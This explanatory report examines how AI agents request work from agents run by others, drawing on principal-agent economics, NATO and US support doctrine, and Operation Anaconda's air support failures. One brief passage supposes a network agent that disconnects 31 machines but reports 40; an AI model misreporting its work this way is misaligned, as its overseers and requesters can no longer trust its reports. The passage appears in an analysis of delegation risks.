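# How AI agents can request work from agents they do not control

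## Asking another agent for an effect without controlling it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal over many steps. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web search, a database or a command line, observes the outcome and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines an agent by this loop, so software that sends one prompt to a language model and prints the answer is not an agent. The model does the planning, while ordinary code around it turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. The paper uses "plans" to mean only that an agent produces output that people would associate with planning in a human, and words such as "ask" and "refuse" should be read the same way.

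An agent can use other agents as tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever first requests its services, human or AI. For example, when a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to an agent with specialist knowledge, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with a question, the chatbot is still its user because it made the original request. An agent can send a request as a structured call from one program to another, as a message in plain English, or through a file that both agents read and write.

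The agent that needs a result is the requesting agent, and the agent that can produce it is the providing agent. Each has a controller, meaning the person, organisation or system entitled to direct, change and stop it. Both agents often have the same controller, but getting the result is harder when they don't.

### Sub-agents, and agents that someone else runs

The easy case is a sub-agent that the caller creates. In a multi-agent feature OpenAI offers developers, a "root" agent can start a sub-agent, give it a first task, add more work later and interrupt it. The sub-agents share the root's model and tools, and they can create their own sub-agents. The root collects their results, reconciles conflicting findings and writes the final answer. No one outside this group of agents gives a sub-agent work, so it never has to weigh the root's request against an outsider's.

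Microsoft names both situations in Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents, which offers "inline" agents, also known as child agents, and "connected" agents. Microsoft describes a child agent as a small, reusable workflow inside the main agent, with which it shares context. A connected agent has its own tools, knowledge and logic for deciding what to do next. Microsoft recommends child agents where one developer or a small team manages everything, and lists independent management by several teams among the reasons for using connected agents. A builder removes a child agent by selecting "Delete". For a connected agent, the option is "Disconnect agent", which ends the caller's use of the agent but leaves the agent itself in place.

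The makers of a connected agent also control access to it. According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, they must publish the agent before anyone can call it, and they can use a setting to block all other agents. But one person can own both agents and keep them separate for tidiness, in which case that person controls both. The way the software is packaged is therefore only a clue to who controls an agent.

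Agents can also delegate work to other companies' agents. Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026), a March product update, announced that Copilot Studio agents could do this over the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for sending tasks to agents that others run. The update gives the example of a bank where the loan department has an agent for mortgage applications and the banking department has another for account inquiries. A customer who asks about both gets a single answer.

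The bank example is a vendor's illustration, and an easy case, because the two departments' agents never have conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and as of mid-2026 had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

### Forty machines and a pay run

Suppose instead that a company has three agents, each run by a different team. The security team's agent finds 40 machines that show signs of the same intrusion and asks the network team's agent to disconnect them. The payroll team's agent asks the network agent to keep 12 of them online until the pay run ends. Neither the security team nor the payroll team controls the network agent, because only the network team can rewrite its instructions or stop it.

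Nobody disputes the other 28 machines. For the 12, both requests are sensible, and the network agent cannot carry out both as they stand.

An effect is the change in the world that the requester wants, as distinct from the method that brings it about, and "disconnect" could be read as either. The security team presumably wants to stop the intruder from spreading. Taking the machines off the network achieves that. A rule that lets the 12 machines reach only the payroll server would achieve most of it, but would leave that server exposed. A security agent that asks for containment leaves the network agent free to find the second solution, while asking for disconnection may create an unnecessary conflict.

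The example raises six questions, and all of them come up again wherever one agent needs something from another that it does not control:

1. Who sets the goal? The security agent asks for containment and the payroll agent for an uninterrupted pay run. The network team has a standing goal of its own, which is a network that works.
2. Who chooses the method? The network agent could shut a port on a switch, move the machines to a quarantined part of the network or block their traffic at a firewall. It has the better map of what else each choice would break. The security agent may have better evidence of which one would actually stop the intruder.
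3. Who may refuse? If the network agent has to carry out every request from the security agent, the security team directs it in practice, whatever the organisation chart says.
4. Who ranks competing requests? This is the job of an arbiter, whoever may decide between requests that a providing agent cannot all meet. It could be the network agent applying a fixed rule, the network team's duty manager, or an executive above all three teams.
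5. Who checks the result? The network agent can report that it has finished. The security agent could also try to reach the 40 machines and see whether any of them respond.
6. Who answers for harm? Salaries may go out late, or the intrusion may spread from one of the 12 machines that stayed online.

Armed forces try to settle such questions in advance by naming a supported commander, who receives help with a mission, and a supporting commander, who provides that help with forces they still command. The company in the example may not have settled any of these questions.

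All three teams at least work for the same firm, so someone above them could arbitrate. Reid and colleagues would class this example as "singular governance", in which one organisation governs every agent and has reach over the whole system. Under what they call federated governance, several organisations share an agreed set of rules and each loses that "unilateral reach". If the company rented its network from an outside provider, no executive would have authority over both sides, and the company would have to rely on the contract. But executives' authority over the whole firm does not automatically give each department the same authority. During an intrusion, the security team has about as little power to direct the network agent as an outside customer would.

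### Why the security team does not run its own network agent

If the security team responded by building its own agent to disconnect machines, the payroll team could do the same. Because the company has only one network, both agents would control the same switches. They would continue the dispute by undoing each other's settings, and no one would be in a position to recognize it as a dispute. OpenAI's guidance for its sub-agents is also to prefer one agent where several would compete over the same changeable resource, even though those agents have a single owner. Sharing a scarce capability through one provider at least brings the competing requests to one place.

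Expertise is another reason to ask a separate agent. Microsoft's first test for splitting one off is whether the work is complex enough to need its own tools or knowledge. By Microsoft's rule of thumb, an agent can start to get worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 40 to choose from, so an agent that tries to do everything itself may get worse at its main job. Organisations faced a similar constraint before AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) notes, drawing on the management literature, that firms depend on outside providers when building the same capability themselves would be slow or expensive.

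Microsoft also advises separating agents when their work needs different access controls, as work with payroll data does. But a request to another agent can itself leak confidential information. Copilot Studio passes the conversation history to the connected agent by default, so a payroll agent that asks for 12 machines to stay online might send salary details with the request unless its builder has turned off history sharing.

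Liability is also a reason not to give an agent direct control. A team whose agent can cut off any machine in the company will have to explain every machine it cuts off wrongly. Reid and colleagues also cite an old rule of human organisations that no single actor should be able to both initiate and approve a consequential action. An agent that detects intrusions and disconnects machines on its own evidence breaks that rule. Requiring it to ask the network team's agent restores the check, provided that the network side actually reviews the request.

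The requester cannot stop the providing agent or put its own request first. It also sees less of the providing agent's work. Microsoft notes that a connected agent keeps separate transcripts, which someone has to match with the caller's to reconstruct what happened. The requester also doesn't control when the providing agent changes. When the network team publishes a new version, callers get the new behaviour, but the description the calling agent uses to decide when to call it does not update automatically, so someone on the caller's side has to notice the change and edit the description.

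Responsibility also becomes less clear. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the notes to a survey of 30 agent products, describes chains that run from the company that trained the model through the builder of the agent to the organisation that deploys it, with no single entity bearing clear responsibility. That finding concerns the layers inside one agent, and a request from one agent to another joins two such chains.

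Even the network team's control may be incomplete. Park distinguishes what a vendor fixes when it trains a model from what the customer can still adjust through prompts and workflows, and argues that managers stay responsible for decisions whose boundaries the vendor has set. Reid and colleagues are less strict and treat the vendor and the customer as jointly deploying one agent. The example requires only that the network team can direct, change and stop its agent and that the other two teams cannot. But if the network agent will not do something because of how the vendor trained its model, complaining to the network team may not help much.

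### Who knows, and who decides

Economists study a similar situation called the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on the principal's behalf, and cannot observe everything the agent knows or does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that delegate to one another. Hidden information is what the principal could not find out before delegating, such as whether the network agent has an up-to-date inventory of machines. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards that the principal cannot observe. For example, the network agent might cut off 31 machines and report 40. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it got.

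Rauba and colleagues emphasize AI agents that pursue goals of their own, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a principal and an agent with identical incentives can still get a result the principal does not want if one of them knows things the other does not. For example, a network agent that gives containment top priority will disconnect the wrong machines if its inventory is out of date.

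The textbook remedies fit the example badly. Rauba and colleagues describe a gold mine owner who cannot see whether the miner works hard. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected payoff is $1,000. With a $100 bonus paid only after a rich find, the miner works hard and the expected payoff rises to about $1,433. The owner can offer that bonus because the owner sets the miner's pay, but the security team sets neither the network agent's instructions nor its rewards. The network agent's principal is the network team, and the security agent is closer to a customer. The security agent can still monitor the result, which reduces the loss without eliminating it, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026).

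The right to decide does not guarantee control either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because she might pick something worse. In their model, the superior learns the relevant facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior makes her own choice when she is informed, so the subordinate's proposal goes through only when the subordinate is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

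If the network team's manager has time to look properly into one disconnection in ten, and the network agent has the facts nine times in ten, the manager decides 10 per cent of cases and the agent 81 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. In Aghion and Tirole's account, overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate, and a suspected intrusion creates a lot of both.

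Their model concerns a superior and a subordinate, but the reasoning also applies to a requester with no formal authority. The security agent holds the evidence that those 40 machines are compromised. If the network team cannot check that evidence in the time available, it will probably approve the list as it comes, and the security agent will in effect have made the decision. Park similarly argues that when managers rely on AI advice, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. The payroll agent has similar influence because it holds the information about when the pay run ends, which the network team also has no quick way to check.

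## The military support relationship in NATO and United States doctrine

Commanders often need forces that they do not command. An army unit may need aircraft that belong to the air force, and the air force may have promised the same aircraft to another unit. NATO and the United States both have written rules for this, which divide a commander's power over a force into grades. The weakest grade, called support, gives a commander help from forces that stay under someone else's command.

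### Four grades of authority

The US Air Force doctrine manual *Command and Control* (2025) lists four main grades of authority. The broadest, combatant command, belongs to the senior officer in charge of US forces in a region or of a function such as transport. That officer can organise forces, set their tasks and objectives, and direct their joint training and logistics, but cannot delegate combatant command.

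That officer can delegate operational control, which still includes the power to organise forces, give them tasks and choose their objectives, but excludes logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training. Tactical control is narrower still. It lets a commander direct a force's movements within an area as a particular mission or task requires, but not reorganise the force.

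A commander with operational control of a helicopter squadron can split it between two task groups and give it a new mission. A commander with tactical control can send it to a particular valley by dawn but cannot split it up. A commander who only receives support from the squadron can ask for troops to be on a ridge by dawn, but the squadron's own superior decides which aircraft will carry them and by what route.

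Combatant command includes operational control, which includes tactical control. Support applies when neither operational nor tactical control is appropriate. The manual also describes a weaker arrangement called coordinating authority, under which one officer can require others to consult but not to agree.

NATO and the United States use some of the same command terms for different powers. According to *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships* (Prescott, 2022), only a commander with "operational command" can reorganise NATO forces to suit a mission. NATO traditionally gives that authority to its Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). An American commander with "operational control" can therefore reorganise forces in a way that a NATO commander with "operational control" cannot.

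Even within one country's forces, officers disagree about what a grade allows. *JTF level Command Relationships & Joint Force Organization* (Luck and Findlay, 2007) describes frequent confusion over tactical control in joint task forces (JTFs), which are temporary commands drawn from several services. The headquarters that lent a force often kept acting as if it decided how to use that force. The headquarters that borrowed the force wanted more authority but did not ask what authority it already had, and it often left the borrowed unit out of its planning.

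The problem remained ten years later. *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper from Joint Staff J7, the training directorate of the US Joint Staff, mentions a task force that made up its own grade, "TACON (+)", to make clear that it could task and position a borrowed force but not reorganise it. The directorate advises writing the specific powers into the order, because the name of the grade will not settle them.

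### How a support relationship works

A support relationship needs a supported commander, a supporting commander, and an establishing authority, the common superior who sets it up. Prescott, a US Army officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes how work passes between them.

The establishing authority, usually SACEUR in a NATO operation, first states the desired effects, their order and the priorities. For each effect, it then names the commander best equipped to plan and coordinate it as the supported commander, and assigns one or more supporting commanders. It should also make sure they have enough resources.

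A commander can have the supporting role even in their own area. In one of Prescott's fictitious examples, the desired effect is freedom of navigation across SACEUR's whole area. Allied Maritime Command becomes the supported command because it knows the sea best, and a regional task force supports it, even though some of the most important waters are in the task force's area.

The supported commander is primarily responsible for achieving the effect. He or she explains the intent, gives general direction on timing and location, and ranks the missions and targets. The supporting commander works out what capabilities the effect requires and how to use them, then gives the orders to his or her own forces. If those forces are not enough, the supporting commander must tell the establishing authority and ask for more.

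Before the operation starts, the two sides should also agree in writing on what each needs from the other, how they will coordinate and what they will do if plans change. Joint Staff J7 advises the supported commander to raise any later disagreement with the supporting commander first, and to go to the establishing authority only if that fails. The establishing authority then settles the dispute, often by moving resources or clarifying which task comes first.

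This process does not let a supporting commander refuse a request merely because it is inconvenient. Joint Staff J7 makes supporting commanders responsible for finding out what the supported commander needs and providing it, within the priorities set by higher command. In practice, they may decline only if they have a higher-priority task, lack the means, or would put their own people in too much danger.

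In US practice, the supported commander is responsible for risk to the mission, and the supporting commander for risk to the force that carries out the work. The supported commander can therefore veto a supporting commander's plan that endangers the mission. Joint Staff J7 gives as examples a plan that might turn the local population hostile and one that might lead to a large rescue of the supporting force.

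Under this rule, the security team at the company with 40 suspect machines could reject a plan to restart them all if restarting would erase evidence of the intrusion. The network team would still choose what to do instead.

### Who is supported, and for which task

The roles attach to tasks, so one commander can be supported and supporting at the same time. Joint Staff J7 illustrates this with a task force with three jobs. The "area commander" in the table is the officer responsible for a stretch of ground.

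| Task | Priority | Supported commander | Supporting commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids on high-value targets | 1 | Special operations | Area commander, air |
| Offensive operations | 2 | Area commander | Special operations, air |
| Countering ballistic missiles | 3 | Air | Special operations |

Suppose the air commander has enough aircraft for only one job tonight. The aircraft go to another commander's raid, even though the air commander is responsible for the missiles. Joint Staff J7 reminds supporting commanders that helping another commander may take priority over a mission of their own.

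A similar table would have helped in the pay-run example. It would list the security team as supported for containment, the payroll team as supported for the pay run, and the network team as supporting both. An executive above all three teams would have decided beforehand which task took priority. The network agent could then look up the priority for the 12 disputed machines instead of judging which team had the better argument.

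### What the establishing directive contains

The establishing authority puts all this into an order called an establishing directive. According to Joint Staff J7, it should specify:

- the purpose of the support and the desired effect
- the scope of the action
- the forces and resources set aside for it
- the time, place, level and duration of the effort
- its priority relative to other work
- how far the supported commander may direct the supporting effort.

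*Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2007) has an appendix on the contents of establishing directives. *Joint Land Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) includes a worked example for the commander of a theatre's land forces.

A directive can also call for one of four kinds of support, which the U.S. Air Force defines as follows:

- **General support** goes to the supported force as a whole and not to any particular part of it.
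- **Mutual support** is what units give each other against an enemy because of their tasks, positions and capabilities.
- **Direct support** ties a force to one other force and authorises it to answer that force's requests directly.
- **Close support** is action against targets so near the supported force that the two must coordinate in detail, for example over where they fire and move.

The choice between direct and general support affects how a request travels. In direct support, a battalion can call its supporting unit without going through a higher headquarters each time. In general support, the supporting unit serves the whole force, so someone has to divide its help among the parts. Neither arrangement gives the supported force command of the unit that helps it.

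The kind of support can also change from one level of command to the next. Luck and Findlay outline an arrangement in which two senior headquarters have an ordinary support relationship, their subordinate headquarters have direct support, and the units that fight have something close to tactical control. A supporting commander can even give the supported commander tactical control of a unit for a single task, which Joint Staff J7 regards as a sign of trust between the two.

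### A task force that commands on land and asks for the rest

Prescott's fourth example, also fictitious, is a short emergency operation in SACEUR's area. A task force headquarters runs it and has command authority over the ground forces and the units that supply them. But the mission also needs sea, air and special operations effects from forces that don't belong to the task force.

SACEUR names the task force headquarters as the supported command. Allied Maritime Command, Allied Air Command and NATO's Special Operations Headquarters become supporting commands. Each sets up a subordinate headquarters for the operation, keeps command of its own forces, and sends liaison officers to the task force headquarters. Prescott considers these officers pivotal. Without them, the task force staff would have trouble planning around ships and aircraft it does not command.

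Prescott does not say what the operation is for, so suppose that the task force has to bring supplies through a port that enemy boats and drones threaten. The task force's commander can order army engineers to repair the quays. The commander tells Maritime Command that the channel must be safe from Monday onward, and tells Air Command that the drones must be kept away while ships unload. The commander also tells both commands that the port matters more than the coastal road, in case they can protect only one of them.

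Maritime Command then decides which ships to send and where to put them. If Air Command has too few aircraft for the job, it asks SACEUR, who can find more aircraft, take some from a less important task, or accept that the port will open late. The task force commander cannot order a frigate out of the channel to guard the road, and must ask Maritime Command or appeal to SACEUR.

The headquarters therefore gives orders to its land forces and makes requests for everything else. An AI agent is in much the same position when it has its own sub-agents and also calls an agent run by another company.

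### Is support a form of command?

Prescott is emphatic that support is not a command authority. He classifies it as an "interrelationship", which he defines as one between headquarters that have equal influence and no authority over each other. By contrast, Joint Staff J7, setting out definitions from the main US joint publication, states that "Support is a command authority."

The publication has changed since then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official list, *Joint Publications Capstone Series*, now gives *The Joint Force*, the second volume of Joint Publication 1, as the document on how joint commands are organised and controlled. The Air Force's 2025 manual, which reproduces that volume's synopsis of command relationships, still counts support as one of the four primary ones, alongside combatant command, operational control and tactical control, so the American position appears not to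 have changed.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) replaced the edition that Prescott used, and its updates include supported and supporting interrelationships. NATO had no approved definition of the term when Prescott wrote, so his account is best taken as one informed officer's reading of the doctrine in 2022.

Some of the disagreement is about words. In Prescott's own diagrams, the supported commander designates missions and targets and directs coordination, which is close to the American list of powers. On both accounts, the superior who set up the relationship grants the power, and the supported commander cannot reorganise the supporting force or take units from it.

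The difference would matter when the two commanders disagree and cannot reach their superior. If the supported commander has authority, as in US doctrine, his or her choice of target presumably stands until someone overrules it. If the two are equals, neither choice stands, and they have to agree or wait. Joint Staff J7 also argues that support, when backed by enough power, can achieve unity of command, in which one commander directs every force involved. Prescott claims only unity of effort, in which separate commands work towards the same objective.

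American practice comes close to Prescott's view when a request comes from outside the armed forces. When troops help a civilian agency after a disaster, the agency usually leads, but according to Joint Staff J7, military command relationships do not apply between them. The troops stay under the Defense Department's chain of command and help the agency under guidance from their own headquarters. This is probably the better comparison for AI agents that belong to different companies, since no common superior has given the requester any authority.

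### Mission command

Whichever account is right, the supported commander cannot tell the supporting forces how to do their work. The commander has to rely on what NATO and the US military call mission command, which means explaining the purpose and the desired effect and leaving the method to others. A 2026 proposal by Nichols applies this idea to directing AI agents.

Prescott lists four requirements. Subordinate and supporting commands must understand the intent and what each of them should contribute. The commander should control them as little as possible but remains responsible for what they do. The commands must know what effect they are to create and why. They also need enough resources and the freedom to decide how to use them.

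Knowing the reason for an effect lets the supporting commander adapt when the situation changes. For example, an air commander who is asked to destroy a bridge by Thursday, and knows that the purpose is to keep enemy tanks on the far bank, can notice that the tanks have started to cross at a ford and attack the ford instead. Without the reason, the air commander would destroy the bridge and have to wait for a new request to attack the ford, which the supported commander might not know about.

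Under mission command, commanders still set priorities and restrictions and keep some decisions for themselves. Reaching a common understanding also takes effort that a senior officer quoted in Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command and Cross-domain Synergy* calls "remarkable". The paper recommends checking how other people interpret a statement of intent before issuing it. It also warns that a supported commander may not know enough about special operations, cyber or space forces to ask for the right thing.

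Some work does not suit this approach. The same paper cites a US concept document that lists work needing more detailed control: nuclear weapons, air traffic control, and activities that are mainly about synchronising resources efficiently. A company network might be closer to air traffic control than to a battle. If so, the network agent should be free to choose how to isolate a machine, but have much less freedom over when to change a setting that every other team depends on.

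### Access to forces instead of ownership

Support is much more trouble than giving each commander the forces they need, but Luck and Findlay still recommended it, and they thought it was often the most suitable relationship for complex operations. They wanted commanders to learn to plan around "access to others' forces" instead of demanding ownership.

Their argument rests largely on scarcity, since many commanders want aircraft and special operations forces and there are never enough for all of them. The US Air Force did not have the resources to give every task force its own air operations centre, so it kept its aircraft under one air commander for the whole theatre, who could move them quickly between task forces. US ground troops depended on a separate air command of this kind in Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002.

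Luck and Findlay acknowledge that a task force can lose some of its own flexibility if it has too little say in how the theatre commander divides up the aircraft. They distinguish the support relationship, which a higher commander must order, from "HANDCON", military slang for commanders merely agreeing among themselves to cooperate. The supporting commander cannot "simply provide some forces and walk away". In the 2007 paper, the supporting commander is in essence responsible for the supported commander's success. The 2017 paper uses the phrase "enabling the success", a weaker duty that is easier to reconcile with the rule that the supported commander answers for the mission.

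Joint Staff J7 writes in its mission command paper that commanders do not need to own a capability if they are assured that it will be available, within the higher commander's priorities. Without that assurance, every commander has a good reason to want their own supply.

The evidence for these claims is fairly weak. The papers collect what their authors saw and heard at military headquarters, and they do not compare operations that used support with similar ones that did not. They are also not independent of one another, because Findlay co-wrote the 2007 paper and is the contact for both of the later ones. They are good evidence of what experienced staff officers found workable and where confusion arose, but they cannot show how often borrowing forces works better than owning them.

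Prescott also recommends support only when the mission, the size of the area or a shortage of resources rules out a single task force with everything it needs. He says a commander who already has enough forces and authority should give orders instead. Such a commander can still designate a "main effort", the activity most important to the mission, but this focuses the commander's own forces and creates no relationship with anyone else's. By the same reasoning, a developer who controls both AI agents and has no need to share them would do better to have one direct the other.

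### When the priorities change too fast

In a 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Command Relationships in JADO*, Major Salvatore Corrado argued that the arrangement is too rigid for modern war. JADO stands for joint all-domain operations, which combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Corrado argues that under current doctrine, supporting commanders have no authority to change how they prioritise support among different lines of operation. They must wait for a superior to do so, which creates delays that an enemy can exploit when it is disrupting communications and the situation is changing quickly. He wants to let supporting commanders change the priorities themselves and let tactical commanders combine forces from different domains on the spot.

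Joint Staff J7's papers give his complaint some support. The mission command paper concedes that the US military had not fully worked out how to rank requests that cross the boundaries of its major commands, such as those for scarce munitions, transport aircraft or cyber support. The establishing authority for those requests is the office of the Secretary of Defense, far from the fighting.

Existing doctrine leaves commanders some room to reallocate support themselves. Joint Staff J7 encourages them to "self-regulate" by talking to each other and moving capabilities around within the priorities they have. For example, two supported commanders could agree that one of them needs the aircraft more today. But this requires a commander willing to give something up and working communications, and Corrado is worried about situations where communications have failed.

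The Air Force's 2025 manual deals with the same kind of failure as Corrado, though it is not a reply to Corrado. Under what it calls Distributed Control, a theatre's air commander delegates authority to subordinate commanders so that they can carry on if they lose contact. The manual also allows for "conditions-based authorities", powers that are often temporary and that commanders write into a plan in advance. Control from the centre remains the preferred method for now.

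Distributed Control on its own would not solve Corrado's problem. It moves authority down within the air force, while he is asking who should choose between two other commanders who want the same aircraft. A conditions-based authority could help if the establishing directive included it. For example, the directive might let the air commander move aircraft from the raid to the defence of the port after six hours without contact. The establishing authority would still set the priorities, including those for an emergency, but it would have to foresee the emergency.

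Corrado's proposal covers emergencies that nobody foresaw, but the supported commander bears the risk. Borrowing forces makes sense only if the borrower is assured that they will be there. If the air commander may reorder the priorities alone, the air commander becomes the arbiter, and a ground commander who has planned an attack around 20 aircraft may not learn that they have gone elsewhere until they fail to arrive.

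## Operation Anaconda, 2002: air support from a separate command

In March 2002, American, Afghan and other allied troops set out to clear al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters from the Shahi Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Commanders expected light fighting and planned about three days for the mission, called Operation Anaconda. But the first American infantry came under fire from the ridges above them almost as soon as they landed, and they had brought no artillery and only a few mortars. They needed air strikes, which their commander could request but not order.

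There were enough aircraft throughout the battle. Most of the problems arose in turning requests for air support into strikes, and the Army and the Air Force later argued about why.

### Who commanded the troops and who commanded the aircraft

Major General Franklin Hagenbeck ran the operation from Bagram, an air base north of Kabul, with a headquarters drawn from the Army's 10th Mountain Division. His superior, Lieutenant General Paul Mikolashek, commanded the region's land forces from Kuwait. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley commanded the air forces through an operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Mikolashek and Moseley both answered to General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. This put Franks in the position of an establishing authority.

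According to the U.S. Air Force's official history, *Operation Anaconda* (2005), the land commander had formally been the supported commander in Afghanistan since mid-November 2001. But the operations order for Anaconda gave Moseley only six lines of guidance. He was to provide close air support (strikes on enemies near friendly troops) for as long as the operation lasted, provide transport aircraft, and fly in supplies. The guidance did not rank these jobs against his others or specify how far Hagenbeck could direct the strikes, although an establishing directive is supposed to cover both points.

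Kugler's *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan* (2007), a case study for military teaching, shows that Moseley and his operations centre kept authority over every strike and target.

Hagenbeck also depended on two ground forces outside his command. Task Force 11, a special operations unit that scouted the area and hunted enemy leaders, reported to a separate headquarters. A local Afghan militia led by Zia Lodin was to make the main attack. American special forces had trained Zia's men for about a month and agreed on the plan with him, but no American commanded them.

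### How the air component found out

| Date in 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–13 February | Special operations and land planners draw up the plan. Moseley's headquarters has no part in it. |
| 17 February | Mikolashek and Hagenbeck hear the plan. Mikolashek asks how much Moseley knows and orders his staff to coordinate with him. |
| 20 February | Hagenbeck issues the operations order. His headquarters sends 126 briefing slides to the air operations centre. |
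| 22 February | Major General John Corley, the centre's director, hears of the operation at a routine nightly meeting. |
| 23 February | Moseley, who is travelling, learns of it. |
| 25 February | Moseley gets a formal briefing. Planners settle how much fuel the operation needs. |
| 26 February | Franks approves the final plan by video link. Bad weather then delays the start, due on 28 February. |
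| 2 March | The operation begins. |

The Air Force's history also gives 23 February as the date of the order, but Kugler, Baranick and Binnendijk (2009) give the earlier date in *Operation Anaconda*.

Mikolashek had asked the right question on 17 February, but three days passed before staff officers began to coordinate seriously. Moseley had no formal representative at Mikolashek's daily video conferences until the middle of the month or later. Some airmen knew about the plan early because they were working with the special operations teams that conceived it, but this did not get the news to anyone who could move aircraft or set up a control system.

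According to Kugler, airmen attached to Hagenbeck's headquarters proposed two days of heavy bombing before the troops went in. Army officers refused because the bombing would warn the enemy, who might escape as many had from Tora Bora in December. The refusal was reasonable given the operation's purpose, but it left the aircraft with a small part in the plan, and nobody prepared for a larger one.

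At the video conference on 26 February, Moseley told Franks that he could be ready on time if he had approved targets, a way to keep aircraft and bombs apart, and clear information about supplies and the ground controllers' equipment. His staff then began checking, and he said "it was apparent we didn't have any of that".

Kugler and colleagues think the notice gave Moseley enough time to find the aircraft Hagenbeck had asked for, but not enough to build the system for directing them. Hagenbeck had also asked for only a few strikes.

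### Four airmen and a sheet of Plexiglas

In a conventional campaign, an air support operations centre collects requests from units on the ground, ranks them and assigns aircraft to each. Afghanistan did not have one. It had hardly needed one in the autumn of 2001, because the few American teams on the ground were often hundreds of miles apart and could call for strikes through a liaison desk in Saudi Arabia. One officer told the U.S. Air Force that the liaison staff would get up and walk across the room with a request.

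Neither Mikolashek nor Moseley asked for a support centre before Anaconda. The 10th Mountain Division had originally come to guard bases and left behind the air control teams that normally live and train with it. An Air Force colonel says he told Hagenbeck this was a big mistake.

In the ten days before the battle, four airmen went to Bagram and improvised a small version of the missing centre. They could not communicate directly with the strike aircraft, and during the battle they tracked flights in grease pencil on a Plexiglas board. The airman in charge had to persuade liaison officers from other units to sit in the same room, so that he could shout coordinates and ask whether anyone had troops there. When they held a drill the day before the battle, nobody responded because the staff did not know what to do. Several more rehearsals that day went better.

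Managing the airspace would have been difficult even for an experienced staff. More than 35 controllers on the ground were calling for strikes in an area about eight nautical miles square. Bombers, fighters, gunships, drones and helicopters flew above it, and three civilian air routes were also open.

Hagenbeck's staff also misunderstood who could approve a strike. They expected to have that authority across the whole battle area, as in a conventional war. Under the rules for Afghanistan, a controller on the ground could approve a strike to defend friendly troops, but most other targets needed Central Command's permission unless the area had been opened for attack in advance. No areas had been opened when the battle began, so neither the requester nor the provider had the final say on some requests. The security team in the pay-run example would be in a similar position if it learned halfway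 through an intrusion that some disconnections needed the chief executive's approval.

### Requests in the first three days

Aircraft were supposed to hit 13 targets just before the troops landed on 2 March. They had struck about half of them when someone, apparently from a special operations team near the targets, radioed them to stop. According to the U.S. Air Force, nobody had told the teams about the strikes, and the teams thought their own side was bombing them.

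Zia's column was on its way to the valley at the time. An American gunship had already mistaken some of its vehicles for the enemy and fired on them, killing one American and two Afghans. Kugler writes that the Afghans had expected nearly an hour of bombing but heard only three bombs. Enemy mortars then fired on them. Their American guides called for air strikes, but only one aircraft was available because the others were busy over the valley. Zia pulled his men back and took them home that afternoon. This left about 200 American infantry in the valley without the force that was supposed to make the main attack.

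The aircraft did respond, dropping 177 guided bombs in the first 24 hours and 751 bombs of all kinds in the first 72, by the U.S. Air Force's count. Kugler says that emergency requests got immediate approval and that most others led to a strike within a few minutes. But frustrated Army commanders believed that some non-emergency requests took 25 to 45 minutes.

Other requests led to no strike. On 4 March a B-52 bomber spent more than three hours over the valley while different controllers gave it new targets, changed the type of bomb they wanted and sent it away to make room for other aircraft. After ten attempts it flew home with its 12 guided and 27 unguided bombs still on board.

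The ground and air commands also disagreed about what a request should contain. The infantry often knew only that fire was coming from somewhere on a ridge, and wanted aircraft to suppress the whole area. But to get guided bombs, they had to supply the coordinates of a precise point. Hagenbeck's headquarters complained that it had to fight this habit of "point targeting" to get the effect it wanted. Some controllers lacked the laser equipment to work out coordinates, and their maps were not detailed enough to use instead. So even a supported commander who was free to ask for an effect had to translate it into terms the air command's weapons could use.

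The commander and the air support cell also argued over a truck. Staff at Bagram saw it on live drone video, apparently carrying supplies to the enemy, and the commander ordered the cell to destroy it. The cell replied that it had requests from troops under fire, but he repeated the order. One group of fighter aircraft could not find the truck and ran low on fuel, and a second group failed to hit it. The airman in charge thought the chase was a waste. But under the doctrine of support, the supported commander ranks the targets, so the cell was right to send the aircraft once he had insisted.

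The worst losses came on the night of 3–4 March, when Task Force 11 tried to land a scouting team on Takur Ghar, the mountain overlooking the valley. Enemy fire hit the first helicopter, and one man fell out. Seven Americans died there and in the attempts to rescue him. Kugler and colleagues say that neither the Army nor the Air Force had received enough warning of the mission to help. Aircraft came quickly once the survivors called for them. The controller with the rescue force estimated that he directed about 30 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) that day.

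Eight Americans and three Afghans died in the operation. The U.S. Air Force counts 80 Americans wounded, while Kugler says more than 50. Kugler puts the number of strike sorties at about 900, and the Air Force's database records just over 3,500 weapons dropped between 2 and 15 March. Nobody knows how many enemy fighters died. An Army report at the time claimed 813, but Kugler and colleagues give estimates from 50 to 500.

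### The Army's complaint and the Air Force's reply

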